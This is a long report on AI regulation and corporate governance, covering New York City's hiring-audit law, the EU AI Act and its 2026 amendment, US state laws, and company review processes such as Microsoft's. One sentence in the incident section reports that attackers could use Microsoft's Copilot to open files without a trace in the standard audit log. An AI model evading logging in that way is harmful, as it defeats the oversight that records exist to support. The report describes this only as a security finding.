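Few employers have published audit reports or transparency notices. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for compliance with the law. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and transparency notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, another 2024 paper, cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

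These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, or may have used them only for jobs outside the city. Employers may also send notices by post or email, which the investigators would not have seen. But the main difficulty is that each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and does not have to tell anyone if it decides the tool is not.

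The city's definition makes it easy for employers to reach that conclusion. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each is covered. An employer that gives all three equal weight is not, even though a low score could still keep someone from getting an interview. The law also does not apply when an employer uses software to search a database of CVs and invite people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates for a specific job.

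Outsiders cannot see how much weight recruiters give a score, and the recruiters may not know either. An employer that expects a bad ratio also has a reason to reduce the tool's official weight or interpret the definition narrowly. This discretion could explain much of the low count even if few employers are breaking the law. It also means the published audits may come disproportionately from employers with good results, so they are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

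Job applicants cannot easily fill the gap. Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports found that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Yet the city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In its guidance, the city asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which they are unlikely to know if the employer never told them about it.

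The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the data they used.

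Those 17 findings were potential violations, not rulings, but the review probably understates the problem. The department knew about all 32 companies because they had already published audits. Neither review could show what was happening at companies that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. These changes should help it deal with the employers it hears about. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation reported on it, and the Comptroller's findings may encourage stricter enforcement. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined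 to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without them. The city is therefore unlikely to question an employer that decides its tool is not covered and so doesn't publish anything or notify anyone.

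## What can government regulation require, and where does it fall short?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure the results of a hiring tool, but not to achieve any particular result. Lawmakers faced similar choices about what to require for food, chemicals and pollution long before they regulated AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare the options by the stage of a firm's work that the state tries to control.

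### Rules on technology, results and management

Technology-based rules specify which equipment or methods firms must use. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let firms decide how to meet it. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require firms to look for hazards, choose their own controls and check that the controls work.

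Food safety shows why a government might regulate how companies plan for hazards. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their process where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and plan what to do if something exceeded the limit. Officials do not approve these plans in advance, but they can inspect records and take samples. A plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food.

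Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of rule depends mainly on two conditions. If officials can measure results cheaply, performance-based rules work well. If firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, officials can find a good method and require every firm to use it. Management-based rules make most sense when neither condition holds, because firms then know much more than the state about their own risks. Firms may have little incentive to look for those risks, but a duty to plan forces them to.

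Much of AI fits this description. CV-ranking software has little in common with a surgical robot, and either may change a great deal between the drafting of a law and the day it takes effect. Results can also be hard to measure, since an official cannot easily tell whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Some results are measurable, though, and a legislature could turn the four-fifths rule into a performance standard by banning hiring tools with an impact ratio below 0.8. It would then have to defend that threshold, whereas a duty to manage the risk of bias lets companies choose their own.

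The main danger is that firms write plans and change nothing. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. The firms do not have to carry the plans out, and the public cannot read them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can do some good, but probably not enough, or reliably enough, to be society's main approach to environmental protection. Environmental regulators can often measure pollution directly, which gives them alternatives that AI regulators may lack.

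### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere mostly issued guidelines and recommendations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has already amended the resulting AI Act, postponing some duties, softening others and adding a new ban.

Most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, which adds no special duties. The next level up covers systems whose main risk is deception. Providers must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless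 this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect. People who publish deep fakes must disclose them.

Most of the Act's detail concerns the remaining level, high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including education, essential services, policing and employment, and one of the listed uses is sorting CVs.

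A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can claim an exemption for a listed system by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows two limits on this exemption. It does not cover systems that profile people, as most CV-ranking tools do. A provider that claims the exemption must also document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, whereas Local Law 144 has no such disclosure duty.

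### What a provider has to do

Once the high-risk rules apply, a vendor that sells CV-ranking software to employers will have to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before selling the software, it must test it against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The metric for bias could be an impact ratio, but the Act does not specify a metric or a threshold.

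The vendor's data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any it finds. Testing for racial bias may require data about race, whose use EU data protection law restricts. The Act therefore lets providers use such data when no alternative would work, provided they strictly control access and delete the data afterwards. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems professionally, and to systems outside the high-risk class, but did not require bias testing in either case.

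Before the sale, the vendor must write technical documentation showing how the software meets the requirements, and must then keep it for ten years. The software must log events automatically. The instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The design must also let a person understand the output, override it and stop the system. Under the Act, the person overseeing the system should be able to keep in mind automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

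The vendor coordinates these duties through a quality management system, in which it sets out in writing how it designs, tests and changes its software, how it handles data and incidents, and which managers and staff are responsible for each part. After the sale, the vendor must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the software breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the software.

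This is management-based regulation with some technology-based elements, such as the logs and the means of stopping the system. As with the meat plants, the company sets the limits and the state can check them later. Food inspectors can also test the meat for bacteria, but the EU has not agreed on an equivalent test for an unfair ranking.

The AI Act also does not require anyone outside the company to check the software before it goes on sale. For seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, providers assess their own compliance, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU rules. An outside body has a role only for some biometric systems. Local Law 144 demands more on this point because it requires an independent auditor, but the AI Act's duties cover far more than one ratio.

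### What the employer has to do

An employer that uses the software is a deployer, with a shorter list of duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities.

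The employer must also tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before using such a system on its own workforce, it must inform the workers and their representatives. But a private employer does not normally have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who a system may harm and what the deployer will do about it. That duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

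According to Osborne Clarke's text, an employer can become a provider without building anything if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A company that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on all of the vendor's duties. The chatbot's developer would have to supply documentation and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. That exception makes it easy for developers to leave the work to customers who know much less about the model.

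### General-purpose models and fines

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Their providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give those companies the information they need to use it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can skip the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

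The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can try to rebut this classification, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The amount of computation is easy to measure but is only an indirect measure of danger. Providers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

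In 2025, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for the Commission on how to do this, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign, such as Meta, has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The highest fines are for banned practices, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of most other duties, including those for general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure normally applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching one of these other duties. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to slightly larger firms, which the EU calls small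 mid-caps, except for banned practices.

### How a technical standard gains legal force

Phrases such as "sufficiently representative" give engineers little technical guidance, so the EU usually has European standards organisations write the technical details. If the Commission then publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and a standard with this effect is called a harmonised standard.

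Companies do not have to use harmonised standards, but without one, a provider must work out its own method and be ready to justify it, with less certainty that an authority will agree. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so a provider that follows a cybersecurity standard is not presumed to meet the requirements on bias. If standards are late or do too little to protect fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. The Code of Practice is weaker because such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, as the European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment.

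By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, was available. CEN and CENELEC wrote it, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision. Vendors now have a harmonised standard for organising their work, but not for deciding whether their data is representative or their software accurate enough.

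Even the effect of this standard is less clear than it looks. The Act's basic rule on the presumption refers to the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, such as those on data and accuracy, but the duty to have a quality management system is in the next part, among providers' obligations. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both parts, but only in a passage about future standards.

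### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
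| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose chatbots, deep fakes and other AI output |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models from before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
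| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Union justified the delay for high-risk systems by pointing to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the law firm COBALT, reminds companies that the delay did not affect the transparency duties.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly delay those demands. The criticism is fair for hiring tools, whose providers will have the same core duties in December 2027 that they would have had in August 2026. But the EU went further elsewhere, moving AI in machinery from the Act's main regime to machinery law and weakening the duty to train staff. Companies previously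 had to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

An exemption for older systems makes the delay matter more. A company that puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the exemption has no end date for tools that private employers use. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make a tool fairer.

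### What other governments have chosen

In the United States, California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, while Colorado's 2024 law, like the EU's high-risk rules, covers AI used in decisions about people.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a frontier safety framework, which links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards those capabilities require. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state does not approve the framework or decide which safeguards are good enough, but developers are legally required to follow the framework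 they publish, a stricter requirement than Massachusetts places on its chemical users.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the state will have a dedicated office to oversee them.

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Deployers would have to assess a system's impact, and people who received an adverse decision would be able to correct their data and appeal. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start date from February 2026 to June 2026, and debate over what it should require continued into 2026.

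The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, put some states' broadband funding at risk and called for a federal statute to override those laws. He singled out Colorado's law for criticism in the order. The order cannot override state laws by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but it can make legislators and companies less sure that those laws will last.

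Britain has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines. In late 2026 the government chose to seek agreement on international principles before introducing a bill. This avoids committing Britain to rules that other countries might not follow. But the AI ethics principles of the late 2010s were also widely shared, and they had little effect until a public authority made some of them binding.

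South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's model. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires companies to manage risks, provide human oversight and tell users about the AI. But the fines are very small, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Central duty | Maximum fine |
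|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Manage, document and oversee risks | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety practices and report incidents quickly | $1 million, then $3 million |
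| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Developers and deployers | Take reasonable care against discrimination | $20,000 per violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI companies, with more duties for high-impact uses | Manage risks and inform users | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

Almost all of these rules are management-based. California and the EU both expect a developer to write down how it handles dangerous capabilities and then follow that plan. The EU can do more about a bad plan, because the Commission can find that a developer has not reduced a systemic risk enough. California can act mainly when a developer fails to publish its framework, breaks it or makes false statements.

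### What the law can do that others cannot

The most obvious advantage of law is that companies must follow it. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has supervised most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. If the company refuses to cooperate, they can impose daily penalties. An internal ethics committee has such powers only while the company's management supports it.

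Law can also put competitors on equal terms. This includes foreign companies, which must appoint a representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there. The exemption for older systems undermines this, because a vendor that enters the market in 2028 will have costs that an established one can avoid.

Regulation gives new rights to people affected by AI. Under the AI Act, a deployer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk tool. Applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and can complain to a public authority. The Act does not provide compensation, so an applicant who wants damages has to use other law, such as anti-discrimination law.

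Legislators can also settle conflicts of values with an authority that companies lack. The European Union's new ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent limits free expression and the freedom to do business. The EU acknowledged this in the amendment, and explained why it considered the limits justified and how it had kept them narrow. The ban covers realistic images of identifiable people and exempts general image generators that have adequate safeguards. A company could adopt the same policy, but it could drop it at any time, and its managers were not elected to make that decision for the EU.

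### Where regulation falls short

Legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The duties for hiring tools will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. To speed up changes, the Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold for general-purpose models and add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, though only within the eight existing areas. The full procedure can be quick when politicians agree. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it became law, including the new ban, eight months later.

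Officials also know less about AI than the companies they regulate. This is the reason for management-based rules, but the gap still matters after a company writes its plan, because someone has to judge whether the plan is good. To evaluate a general-purpose model, for instance, the AI Office needs people who could earn far more by building one. The EU has set up a scientific panel, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors. The amendment's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but leaves the funding to later budgets.

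The rules are vague partly on purpose. One law has to cover exam scoring, border control and credit, so it uses words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". A vendor whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot tell from the Act whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators reply that standards and guidelines will fill in the details and are easier to update than a statute. That is a good answer once those documents exist, but their absence was the main reason for the delay. More precise rules would also have drawbacks, since a fixed ratio might suit a large employer but make little sense for one with 30 applicants.

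Even the EU has limited power outside its own territory. Its inspectors can enter a developer's offices in Dublin, but not its headquarters in San Francisco, where the people who trained the model may work. The EU can compensate by demanding documents and access to the model, and by basing fines on worldwide turnover. These powers work as long as the company wants European customers. American states have the same difficulty with developers elsewhere, and the federal government may also try to override their laws. Britain is seeking international principles to deal with this problem, but developers could ignore an agreement that had no means of enforcement.

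Enforcement is the most serious weakness, because regulation's strengths depend on it. New York City's experience shows that a mandatory audit achieves little when the authority waits for complaints. The EU's system is similar in some ways. Providers classify their own systems and, in most listed areas, certify their own compliance. Several national authorities were not ready when the high-risk rules were due to begin. In California, the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to have the main duties, so such a company may worry more about its reputation than the penalty.

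European regulators will have more means of enforcement than New York City does. Providers will have to register listed high-risk systems, even those they consider exempt, so authorities will have a list of companies to inspect without waiting for a complaint. Authorities will also be able to demand the documentation and logs behind each system, and the possible fines are large enough to matter. It is not yet known whether they will use these powers against a vendor of hiring software, since the duties do not apply until December 2027.

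## How does a company turn a principle into a decision?

AI laws leave many decisions to companies. New York City sets no pass mark for hiring tools, and the EU expects providers to judge which remaining risks are acceptable. Some legal practices also raise ethical questions. *Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) describes an American company that issued credit cards to people with poor credit. It found that customers who failed to pay had used their cards unusually often at pawn shops, massage parlours and marriage counsellors, so it halved the credit limits of current customers who used theirs in the same way. Cutting limits on this basis was legal in itself, but the Federal Trade Commission took action against the company for misrepresenting its scoring model.

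The principle of doing good does not settle whether the company should have done this. Fewer unpaid debts might let it lend to more people, and a lower limit might keep some customers out of trouble. But the policy also penalised people for trying to save their marriages, and could discourage others from getting help. Someone in the company has to weigh these effects, and corporate governance is about who does so, what evidence they see and whether they can say no.

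### From outside demands to a single system

Mäntymäki and colleagues picture the process as an hourglass. The wide top is the company's environment, which includes laws, voluntary principles and pressure from customers, investors and the public. The narrow middle is the organisation, where managers choose a strategy for AI, commit to values and decide how much legal and reputational risk to tolerate. The bottom contains the AI systems, where developers do practical work such as giving each system an ID, approving its algorithms and monitoring its performance. Information also has to travel up to managers, who cannot govern systems they don't know about.

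Microsoft's teams must follow an internal policy called the Responsible AI Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite it, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. An engineer can then follow one policy instead of studying all those laws, but any mistake in the policy will affect many products.

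Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the hourglass model with companies and tested it at one large Finnish financial firm. They checked it against a draft of the EU AI Act, so a company would need to compare it with the final law. The model helps a company trace where a requirement came from, but it is less useful for finding out who can refuse a project.

### Who can say no

The board of directors has the most authority, since it can replace the chief executive and set limits on risk. But boards meet only a few times a year and seldom examine individual products. Some boards assign AI ethics to a committee. At Microsoft, the people in charge of responsible AI regularly meet with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

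Executives have more direct control because they set budgets and release dates. A company can make one executive responsible for AI risk, with the power to settle disputes between a product team and its reviewers. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council of senior executives from across the business. The company's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, which holds oversight meetings every quarter.

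A responsible AI office usually writes the policy, trains staff and advises on difficult cases. Its power depends on whether teams can release products without its approval. Many companies also place junior specialists in their business units to answer simple questions and send hard ones to the central office, an arrangement that one of Hirsch and colleagues' interviewees called "hub and spokes". This scales better than a small central team. Another interviewee, whose team of 12 was trying to support 2,000 deployments around the world, worried about what the team was missing.

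Managers find it hard to ignore a lawyer who says a plan is illegal. Lawyers have less leverage over a plan like the card issuer's, which is legal but may be wrong. Even so, most of the companies that Hirsch and colleagues studied made a privacy manager responsible for data ethics, and others gave the job to the legal or compliance department. The researchers suspect that privacy teams got the job "more by default than by design", because staff already brought them questions about personal data.

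Internal auditors check whether everyone else has followed the rules. They normally can't stop a product, but they can report a problem to the board without going through the managers responsible for it.

Many banks and other large companies organise these roles as "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who build or use a system, who are responsible for controlling its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and responsible AI, who set rules and challenge the first line's judgement. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both. For a hiring tool, the head of recruitment and the engineers would be responsible for controlling the risk of unfairness, the responsible AI office would question their tests, and auditors might later check whether anyone had acted on the results.

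The separation is useful because it means the people who depend on a tool are not its only judges. But owners may leave all the thinking to the reviewers, and auditors who know little about AI may confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was a bad one. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) suggest in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* that sectors such as finance, which already use the three lines for other models, may find it easier to extend them to AI.

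### One hiring tool, from proposal to incident

The current version of Microsoft's Standard has one chapter for AI the company develops and a new one for applications it buys. Each chapter combines requirements that always apply with extra ones for particular situations. Suppose an employer with a similar policy wants to buy a tool that ranks job applicants. The table follows the kinds of steps Microsoft describes, but its division of powers is illustrative, since companies arrange this differently.

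| Step | Who can stop the tool | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Register the proposal | Head of recruitment | Entry with the tool's purpose, setting and known limits |
| Rate the risk | Responsible AI office, if the use is prohibited | Answers to the screening questions and the rating |
| Assess the impact | Legal department, if the use is unlawful | People affected, likely harms and foreseeable misuse |
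| Test | Engineering lead | Results, data used and version tested |
| Review | Review board, if it has that power | Decision, reasons and any dissent |
| Set conditions | Responsible AI office, until the team meets them | Each condition, with an owner and a deadline |
| Sign off | Executive owner | Remaining risk and the reason for accepting it |
| Monitor | Trained staff who oversee the tool | Logs, complaints and repeated test results |
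| Respond to an incident | Executive owner or incident manager | Cause, people affected, correction and notice to the vendor |

The risk rating determines how much scrutiny the tool gets. Microsoft prohibits what it calls Restricted Uses and requires a special review for Sensitive Uses. Sensitive Uses include systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that ranks applicants would probably count as sensitive because it affects who gets a job.

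For generative AI releases, Microsoft's employees answer a few factual questions, and software gives them the relevant requirements. This saves time, but the answers come from people who may want a quick approval. New York City has a similar problem because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to make sure the assessments fit the product.

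Suppose the employer requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and the test gives 0.73 for women. The review board could reject the tool or approve a three-month trial that requires recruiters to read every application just below the cut-off and engineers to repeat the test at the end. The executive owner would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Under Microsoft's policy for applications it buys, teams document the remaining risk and why they decided to proceed. This may be the most valuable record, because an auditor can later see what the company knew and who accepted the risk. But it could also embarrass the company in court, which gives staff a reason to write less frankly. An interviewee in Hadley and colleagues' study complained that audit paperwork is useless when lawyers withhold it under legal privilege.

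The policy also covers what happens after launch. The staff who oversee an application need training and a way to override or halt it, and teams must have a plan for incidents. Good logs matter too. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Microsoft had also recorded the activity in a separate system, which made it much easier to check for harm. It searched more than 90 million log entries and found no evidence that customers had been harmed.

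Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI releases. It reported what share of the Sensitive Use cases involved AI agents and what share were built for particular customers, but not what share reviewers rejected or changed. Readers can therefore tell that the process is busy, but can learn little about how strict it is.

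### Inside the review board

In 2023, Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight of them had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Both boards in finance and three of the four in health care could decide whether a project went ahead. The boards at a technology company and a government body could only advise.

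The boards had little else in common. Of the five that could decide, one decided by majority vote, one required a unanimous vote, two worked by consensus and one left the decision to its co-chairs. Members included clinicians, statisticians, privacy officers and lawyers. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely reviews from people whose main jobs came first. At one financial firm, approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model but take up to a month for a complex one. In one health organisation, tools that worked with electronic patient records could take more than a year.

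An ethics committee may have more influence than its number of vetoes suggests. The data ethics committees in Hirsch and colleagues' study generally worked by consensus, and might keep adjusting a project until every member was comfortable with it. Such a committee could improve many products while rejecting almost none. Some committees did use a veto, and Hirsch and colleagues cite press reports that Microsoft's AI ethics committee had blocked major sales on ethical grounds.

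The standard these committees applied was less clear. Only three of the 14 interviewees from companies said their employer had formal principles for advanced analytics and AI. Most companies relied on tests such as the Golden Rule or whether a plan "feels right", which are easy to use but hard to teach or apply consistently. One Silicon Valley company tried to turn its principles into a reusable set of questions and gave up after 34 pages.

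A pharmaceutical company and a health care company had a more promising method. They stored their past decisions and used them as precedents, much as courts do. This made later reviews quicker and gave staff guidance that was more specific than a principle and more consistent than intuition. Doctors similarly draw on past cases to apply the principles of medical ethics.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. They rely mostly on the opinions of practitioners, some of whom they recruited at a conference on fairness and accountability, and they did not compare the products of organisations with and without boards. Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success. Some organisations counted reviews or registered tools, and one person suggested that not being sued might be a measure. Thirteen of the 17 mentioned tension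 between responsible AI and profit, the most common obstacle.

### What frameworks and certificates add

A company does not have to invent its process from scratch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and an inventory of AI systems.
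- Map means describing a system's purpose and setting, the people it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure means testing for those risks, including bias, and involving people who did not build the system.
- Manage means deciding whether to go ahead, dealing with the most serious risks first and being able to switch the system off.

For the hiring tool, a team would map the risk that the tool disadvantages women, measure that risk with the impact ratio and manage it by changing, restricting or rejecting the tool. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so it does not set an acceptable ratio. Microsoft organises its process around the four functions and adds a central review before release. NIST does not certify companies under the framework, so a company that says it follows it may have done a lot or very little.

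Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set objectives. The organisation must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, choose controls, and justify leaving out any on the standard's list. It must also carry out internal audits, have managers review the results, and correct any problems. An outside body checks all this before issuing a certificate and normally returns every year.

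Customers can learn little about any one product from the certificate because the standard sets no minimum score for accuracy or fairness. An employer could measure a ratio of 0.73, record why it accepts the risk, schedule another test and still meet the standard. The auditors also examine only a sample of the organisation's work, within the part of the business that the certificate covers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the development platform Foundry among the products its certification covers. Customers can infer that an outside auditor has examined the processes behind Copilot, but not that Copilot's answers are correct.

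Certification can still help a buyer who has too many suppliers to inspect each one, because a certificate at least shows that someone at the supplier is responsible for AI and that records exist. It does not replace the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. A separate European standard covers that requirement.

### How common these structures are

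Surveys suggest that AI governance has become common, though they define it loosely. In 2025 the International Association of Privacy Professionals and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, published a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. In that survey, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were nearly 90% of those already using AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,491 people in mid-2024 and published the results in 2025. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive oversaw its governance and 17% said the board did.

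Both publishers benefit if companies take AI governance seriously, and privacy professionals are more likely than most people to work at companies that do. "Working on" governance could also mean anything from drafting a policy to running a board with veto power.

In older research, Hirsch and colleagues asked companies more precisely about their structures. They sent a survey to 246 companies in late 2019 through five trade associations and think tanks, and received 51 responses, only 24 of them complete. About a third of respondents had a committee or similar body that formally screened for ethical risks, while around 40% had only an informal process or none. About 17% had a chief data ethics officer, compared with almost 90% that had a chief privacy officer. The research received money from Ohio State University and a gift from Facebook. The researchers warn that their sample probably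 gives an optimistic picture.

A 2022 report that Hadley and colleagues cite found that 56% of more than 850 organisations relied entirely on a chief data officer or someone in a similar role to ensure responsible AI. A single person can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is accountable. But the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed pointed out that this person may have too much work, too narrow a background or a conflict of interest, and may leave.

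### Why companies do more than the law requires

Hirsch and colleagues interviewed 23 people between 2017 and 2019, mostly managers responsible for data ethics and the lawyers and consultants who advised them. American law then contained little about AI, so they asked why companies bothered with data ethics. Reputation and trust were among the most frequent answers. A company can lose customers over something legal, and regulators and business partners may also become more suspicious of the company.

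Many companies also expected regulation. Some hoped good behaviour would make it unnecessary, some wanted lawmakers to copy their methods, and some wanted to be ready before their competitors. Technology companies worried about losing data scientists, who were in short supply and could leave if the work offended their values.

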